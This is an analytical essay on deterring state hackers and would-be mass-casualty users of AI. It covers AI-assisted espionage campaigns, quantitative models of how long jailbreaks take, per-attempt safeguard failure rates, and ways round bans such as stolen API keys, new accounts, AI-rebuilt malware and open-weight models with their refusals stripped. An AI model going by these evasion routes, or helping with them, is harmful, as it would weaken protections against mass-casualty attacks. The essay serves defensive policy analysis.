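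Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the revival of Chinese hacking. China may never have meant to stop, and the lull may have lasted only while it moved the work from careless army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Or China may have kept its promise while it benefited from good relations with the United States, and lost interest in keeping it once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

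If the second explanation is right, political costs did deter China for a time. Wilner observed of al-Qaeda that a threat works only if the other side expects to be better off complying. A country that faces tariffs whether or not it steals has less reason to stop stealing.

Some of the hacking may also have moved elsewhere. Segal and Laskai report more Chinese attacks in other countries in 2015, particularly in Southeast Asia. FireEye found an overall decline across the United States and 25 other countries, but only two of the 25 were in Southeast Asia. It also describes a group that seems to have stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 and then broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

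### Indictments, sanctions and seizures

An indictment can restrict where hackers travel and expose their methods even if they are never tried. Occasionally it leads to a conviction. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman charged in August 2014 over the theft of military aircraft designs, pleaded guilty in March 2016. Yet commercial hacking was reviving when the Justice Department charged three people from the Chinese security company Boyusec in November 2017, and Joyce was still complaining about the hacking a year later.

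Sanctions can cost a government much more than it gains from an attack, but they deter it only if it thinks they are likely enough. Suppose a government values a set of stolen secrets at $200 million and thinks sanctions would cost its economy $2 billion. It should hold back only if it puts the chance of sanctions above 10 percent.

Recent events have probably lowered China's estimate of that chance. In a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, hackers linked to China broke into telephone companies around the world and the network of one US state's Army National Guard. In December 2025 the United States halted plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over the campaign, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). Under a trade truce agreed in October, Washington would not impose 100 percent tariffs and Beijing would delay export controls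 on rare earth minerals. Sanctions could have led the United States to lose this truce, whereas in 2015 it was China that stood to lose a summit. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) describes punishing state hackers as a lower priority for the administration than trade with China.

Segal and Laskai recommend sanctioning the companies that receive stolen secrets, because those that trade with the United States have profits to lose. This resembles the pressure that brand owners put on spammers' banks. They also suggest that companies plant fake data on their own networks. Thieves who can't tell real designs from fake ones gain less from a successful theft, and checking the designs wastes their experts' time, much as scam-baiting wastes a scammer's.

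Governments can also target the tools that attackers use. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the domains of QScan and QTRouter, two platforms it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against critical infrastructure. Seizing domains is closer to denial than to punishment, because the operators need new ones before they can use the platforms in the same way again. When police seized booters' domains in 2022, most of the sites came back within days. A government has more money and staff for rebuilding than a booter's owner.

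Public accusations also have to be accurate to do political damage. China's foreign ministry said the announcement about QScan and QTRouter lacked evidence and accused the United States of hacking Chinese infrastructure (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). The Justice Department first said the hackers' victims included the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA, but two days later it called them targets and said the hackers had breached only some of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*).

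### North Korea steals for revenue

North Korea's hackers steal both money and secrets for the state, so profit matters more to their government than to most others. RAND cites claims that the country puts 10 to 20 percent of its military budget into cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. If those figures are right and the whole sum could be spent, that theft would pay for roughly two to four years of cyber operations.

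Hackers who stay in North Korea or another country that protects them are unlikely to be arrested. More sanctions may also do little to deter North Korea, which is already under heavy ones. They may even make theft more attractive by closing off legal ways to earn foreign currency, which lowers A, the value of the next best option.

North Korea is more exposed when it tries to spend what it has stolen. Like any thief, it has to turn cryptocurrency into something its suppliers will accept. An exchange that freezes the coins, or a ransomware victim who refuses to pay, deprives it of revenue even if the hackers themselves are safe.

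Such losses would have to be very large to make the whole programme unprofitable. If it costs $600 million a year and steals $1.5 billion, exchanges and police would have to block or recover more than 60 percent of the stolen funds before the programme lost money. The government might continue even then, because it can pay hackers at home in its own currency but needs foreign money for imports. It would also still want the intelligence the hackers collect.

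### State hackers and AI models

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's commercial AI programming tool, to hack organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence". The hackers automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, from scouting networks to preparing stolen data, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but broke into only a few.

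Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a group whose targets and methods fit Russian state espionage. Other researchers have linked the group to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software for a drone's vision system. It also compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine.

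A second group was made up of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and at least two of them were undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations. One of their automated systems searched network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. The group gathered material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but its hands-on break-ins were mostly against victims inside China, so its connection to the state is uncertain.

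AI could ease the shortage of experts that forces states to choose among targets. If two students can use AI to search for new flaws around the clock, an intelligence agency can investigate targets it would once have skipped. It may also guard its exploits less closely if it can replace them easily.

### What detection and bans cost the operators

Security companies have traditionally slowed spies down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces the spies to write more. The Russian group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its tools, then to alter and rebuild the tools until the products no longer detected them. Suppose rebuilding a tool by hand takes 200 hours at $50 an hour, and defenders detect 20 tools a year. The group would spend $200,000 a year on 4,000 hours of skilled work. If AI agents can rebuild each tool for $200, the yearly cost falls to $4,000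 and the experts can do other work. Anthropic warns that, at least in theory, capable attackers could now get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

However, a group that relies on a company's model lets the company see what it is doing. Anthropic identified the Russian group's targets, its malware and one operator's alias, and it shares such findings with authorities and other companies where appropriate. This may hurt the group more than losing an account, because it has to assume that its plans and infrastructure are known. Even if the group uses AI to rebuild its malware quickly, any targets that were warned still know about the threat.

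The ban itself may do little more than delay a group while it switches accounts or companies, as Boko Haram's units did, unless the group has to settle for a weaker model. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's data on 832 accounts, cautions that the most sophisticated attackers may already use open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. With a private model, nobody else can see the operation, but the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones.

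Attackers can also get around a ban by using stolen access. One French-speaking political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on keys stolen from other customers. These keys are codes that let software use an AI model and charge the owner's account, so the activity also looked like the owners' own. State hackers could do the same, and they have more experience than most attackers in stealing credentials.

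## What safeguards can do against would-be mass-casualty users of AI

Mass-casualty misuse is the use of an AI model to help kill or injure large numbers of people. How much safeguards can do against it depends on how much the user needs the model and how long they will keep trying. A government that loses access to a commercial model can steal another customer's keys, hire more experts or run its own model, but someone planning a massacre alone may have none of these options.

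### Who needs the help

Lone novices need the most help. Most would probably fail early without it because they lack laboratory training. They also have little money, and nobody takes over when they get tired or discouraged.

A skilled individual needs much less help. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters of 2001, the sender already had years of experience, and a chatbot would have added little. Such people can also look like legitimate customers. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published with the model, that it can reserve the most sensitive biological capabilities for "trusted defenders", but a malicious scientist with the right job might qualify.

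Aum Shinrikyo had money and patience but little practical experience, so a similar group might gain a lot from AI. Such a group could also afford the trainers and spare accounts that Boko Haram's units used to get around refusals. States employ their own scientists, so refusals hinder them least.

### From hours of work to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate what its safeguards achieve against lone novices. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper considers novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts a novice's project as a serious attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

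The developer first measures how hard the safeguards are to evade. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of a project. A red team, people paid to attack the system, then tries to get the model to answer these requests. For each member of the team, the developer records how many requests the model has answered after each hour of work, with partial credit for partly useful answers.

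Banning the testers would interrupt the work, so the developer leaves their accounts open and adds time to their totals whenever they would have been banned. To find out how much time to add, a second red team tries to get past the company's identity checks.

The next step is to estimate the risk with no AI model, with an unprotected model and with a protected one. The formula is the same each time:

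Risk per year = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious projects a year, D is the average damage if one succeeds, p(t) is the chance that a project of length t succeeds, and f(t) is the distribution of project lengths. The risk that the protected model adds is the total with it minus the total without any model.

Safeguards lower p(t) by making the same progress take longer. If a novice uses Q answers a day, n answers take n/Q days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another H(n) days, then

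p_protected(n/Q + H(n)) = p_unprotected(n/Q)

For example, a novice who needs 200 answers and can use ten a day would take 20 days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes 40 more days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 60, but only if they are still trying.

In the invented example below, safeguards make all progress take four times as long. In four months, a project therefore gets only as far as it would in one month with an unprotected model.

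| Length of project | Number in every 100 | Success without AI | Success with an unprotected model | Success with a protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 30 | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 16 months | 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected successes per 100 projects | | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.13 |

The unprotected model adds 0.81 successes per 100 projects and the protected one adds 0.08, so the safeguards remove about 90 percent of the added risk. But the reduction depends on how persistent people are. If 30 projects in every 100 lasted 16 months and only ten lasted four months, the protected model would add 0.16 successes instead of 0.08.

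Of these inputs, only the evasion time comes from testing the safeguards, and the developer has to extrapolate it beyond what the testers did. Experts guess how many people will try, how long they will persist, how much damage a success would do and how likely success is without AI. Tests of the model's abilities help them estimate what an unprotected model would add. They also have to guess how much time criminals could save by opening accounts illegally, because testers can't open accounts that way.

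Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose the assumptions so that any error overstates the risk. They warn that overstating it too much will burden the company with false alarms.

The model assumes that the number of projects stays fixed, which is doubtful. Under the decision rule, a better chance of success should tempt some people to start, and well-known safeguards should discourage others. The model also treats time as the only thing that AI changes. It doesn't separately account for a police visit that ends a project or a novice who gives up after one refusal.

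Testers' motives matter too. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying testers for successful attacks and making sure they own no shares in the company. The researchers also recommend dropping contractors who perform much worse than the rest, partly to prevent boredom. A paid tester may still give up sooner than a militant would. But testers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real novice needs particular answers in a particular order.

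### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long experts take to break safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says AISI testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. For one model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that extracted answers about biological misuse. For a model released six months later, finding a new method took more than seven hours.

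The report does not name the two models, so the comparison can't show that any one company improved 40-fold. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even on a model with strong biological safeguards, it was often much easier to get answers to requests outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this research, puts the time needed to get one model to answer biological requests at about five hours.

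Better protection came mainly from companies putting more effort into it. In attack data from a public contest, a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

Some newer tests measure money or failure rates instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

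The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a model's safeguards fail in one attempt. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 6.2 percent chance of failure for biological weapons and 5.7 percent for chemical weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4 percent chance for chemical weapons. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the chemical safeguards after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests, so novices inventing their own would probably do worse.

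Safeguards can also get weaker from one model to the next. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, resistance to jailbreaks fell during development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. OpenAI rates the model's biological and chemical capabilities as High, the level at which the company requires extra safeguards.

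The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent biosecurity organisation, describes a more specific weakness. With its separate biological filters turned off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1 percent of requests for help in getting around the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. SecureBio reported its first findings to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. The updated model refused every such request even without the filters. Versions with full safeguards had refused them all along, so the weakness would have mattered only to someone who had already got past the filters.

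### What seven hours would stop

AISI expects novices to need far longer than experts to invent a jailbreak, so one that takes seven hours of expert work could take a novice weeks. Most of the non-professional jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. If would-be killers were no more persistent, strong biological safeguards would stop nearly all of them from inventing a jailbreak.

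Would-be mass-casualty attackers may well be more persistent than hobbyists, who lose only some amusement if they give up. The best evidence that friction stops people comes from much milder offences, such as the booter customers who didn't switch to Bitcoin when PayPal closed the sellers' accounts. Would-be killers who give up after a refusal leave little trace, so nobody knows how many there have been.

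The evidence on committed groups is more direct. Boko Haram went to great trouble to use chatbots, although it wanted help with conventional attacks and mostly faced older safeguards. The invented militant in the first worked example would have accepted more than a thousand extra hours of work, so seven would not deter them. A group could also hire someone who already knows how to jailbreak models. Seven hours at $200 an hour would cost $1,400, though that person might refuse the job or report it.

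Safeguards could still reduce a committed group's chances of success by making it use a worse model or act on incomplete answers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. Multiple barriers help most when they fail for different reasons, because a universal jailbreak could otherwise defeat several at once.

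### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that language models gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4 percent with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

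If an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people has a 0.3 percent chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 300 deaths a year. The new abilities would add 1,200, and the two protective measures together would prevent 1,100 of those. The true figures could be much higher, since 100,000 is the minimum death toll. We can't infer from the drop to 0.4 percent what AI safeguards would achieve alone, because the forecast combines them with DNA screening.

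These are opinions about an event with almost no historical record, and many of the experts may share mistaken assumptions. A human-caused epidemic could also begin with a laboratory accident, which safeguards against malicious users would not address.

At least some of the conditions have become less hypothetical. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biological filters off, scored about 61 percent on a virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. A high score doesn't prove that the model can guide a novice through practical work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk (2024)* found that the studies then available were early and often speculative or limited in their methods. In 2025 OpenAI applied its High-level biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that they were necessary.

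Evidence has since emerged on both sides. AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment when they used leading models instead of the internet alone. If 10 percent of people succeeded with the internet alone, about 34 percent would succeed with a model. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, but AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

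A randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site tested whether language models improved people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They thought that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement, the risk would only double, which implies that they see obstacles besides laboratory skill.

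### Fifty attempts or three

Detection is more effective the more attempts a user needs. Suppose each attempt to get past the safeguards carries a 5 percent chance of detection. The chance of making k attempts undetected is then 0.95^k, so about 8 percent of users would be able to make 50 attempts undetected, while 86 percent would be able to make three.

A shared jailbreak could turn the first situation into the second. If 100 people each need 50 attempts to invent a jailbreak, about eight will finish unnoticed. If they can copy one and make it work in three attempts, 86 will. Copying therefore spares them most of the work and most of the risk of detection. The hobbyist who invented the jailbreak took that risk, but probably had an innocent explanation.

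Providers therefore have good reason to find jailbreaks before they spread. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. When people report jailbreaks, OpenAI reproduces them, fixes the weakness and tests again. Clymer and colleagues suggest that providers also buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. That would take cheap jailbreaks off the market, though it could also encourage sellers to find more.

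Fast repairs matter because they can stop an attacker who still needs more answers. The novice who needs 200 answers and gets ten a day would have only ten if the developer fixed the jailbreak after one day. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable threshold, because novices still had months of other work to do. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would therefore be in time, but a month would be too slow if a few answers were enough to cause harm within days.

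Long projects also give a user more chances to be detected after the jailbreak works. If each request had a 1 percent chance of being detected, only 13 percent of users would make 200 requests unnoticed. But a jailbreak that gets past the filter may also get past the system that looks for suspicious users, especially if both rely on the same software. Detection is more likely to keep working if it also uses other evidence, such as earlier refusals on the same account.

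### A new account or an investigation

Detection helps only if something follows from it. The next table keeps the 5 percent chance of detection and changes the consequence.

| Consequence of detection | Users who complete 3 attempts | Users who complete 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation that always ends the project | 86% | 8% |
| An investigation that ends the project one time in ten | 99% | 78% |
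| A ban, after which the user opens a new account | 100% | 100% |

Someone who makes 50 attempts will lose an average of 2.5 accounts to bans. If a new account takes two hours to set up, that adds five hours of work. If identity checks increase the setup time to two weeks, the bans add five weeks, which might discourage a novice. A group with people to lend it their identities would lose less time.

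An AI provider could refuse a wider range of requests from a suspicious user without banning them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to do this with people it has flagged as potentially high risk. This could hinder those users without giving them an obvious reason to open another account, but it does nothing if they already have one that nobody has flagged.

Reporting a user to the police could do much more than banning them, as the Tumbler Ridge case suggested. Fear of a raid led Aum Shinrikyo to dismantle its weapons facilities in 1990, though the same fear hastened the subway attack in 1995. These cases make it plausible that an investigation would stop more committed attackers than a refusal would, but they don't show how often reports from AI companies prevent attacks.

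Mass killers are so rare that most reports could concern innocent people. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning a mass-casualty attack. A monitoring system flags nine of the ten and one in 10,000 of everybody else. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 1,100 for each real plot it catches. Herley's scammers face the same problem when victims are rare. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but they would miss some real plots. Researchers and novelists might also stop asking legitimate questions if they feared being reported to the police.

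Refusals make detection more effective because they force a user to try again. Suppose a user has a 5 percent chance (r) of being detected and permanently stopped after each failed attempt, and each attempt succeeds at Gray Swan's failure rate for the model's chemical safeguards (p). The user's chance of eventually breaking the safeguards is then p / (p + r − p·r), which is 55 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 22 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the model answers the first time, the provider may have only one request to base a report on.

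### The limit set by open-weight models

An attacker blocked by one company's safeguards can try another's, and may be able to use an open-weight model, which anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter. According to AISI, simple and cheap techniques remove the refusals from such models. Users can also switch off any added filters. The developer can't repair private copies or monitor them to detect misuse.

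AISI's report put the gap in general ability between leading closed models and freely available ones at four to eight months. The lower figure comes from a set of standard benchmarks and the higher one from tests of how long a task a model can complete. Neither measures biological assistance directly, so the gap in that area could be larger or smaller.

Open-weight models are still less useful than leading commercial ones, but they limit how much effort a safeguard can make an attacker spend. Suppose a militant values success as much as 10,000 hours of work, and has a 1 percent chance of success with an open-weight model and a 3 percent chance with a leading commercial model. The 2-point difference is worth 200 hours to the militant, who will switch to the open-weight model if getting past the commercial safeguards takes longer than that. Safeguards that take 2,000 hours to get past would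 therefore deter this person no more than safeguards that take slightly over 200.

In this example, the safeguards still cut the chance of success from 3 percent to 1 percent. The benefit disappears once an open-weight model is just as helpful, even if the commercial safeguards are perfect. A poorly protected commercial model has a similar effect, but its owner can still improve the safeguards or ban users. FAR.AI's results suggest that weak commercial safeguards already kept the benefit of safeguards low in July 2026, when an attacker could break the safeguards on two of the four models tested for less than $300 each.

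Developers may be able to publish models that never learned the most dangerous material. AISI reports early evidence that removing some harmful data before training can keep a model from gaining dangerous abilities without affecting harmless ones. It is unclear how precisely this works, and a user might supply the missing information from elsewhere.

Withholding specialised biological tools is also becoming less reliable. Some developers describe a tool in a paper but don't release it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can rebuild such tools from limited information. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards reached 77.9 to 106.6 percent of the published tools' performance, depending on the task. Ordinary users don't have that version, but an equally capable open-weight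 model would give them the same ability without the safeguards.

AISI calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available an "adaptation buffer". Strong safeguards on the leading models can lengthen it, giving governments and companies time to prepare. That preparation could include faster vaccine production, which would reduce the damage from a successful attack (D in Clymer and colleagues' formula), and better screening of DNA orders, which would reduce the chance of success (p(t)). Both would work whichever model an attacker used.

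DNA suppliers will have to improve their screening of orders as AI improves. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8 percent on SecureBio's test of evading screening software. If open-weight models reach that level within a few months, suppliers will need stronger checks by then.
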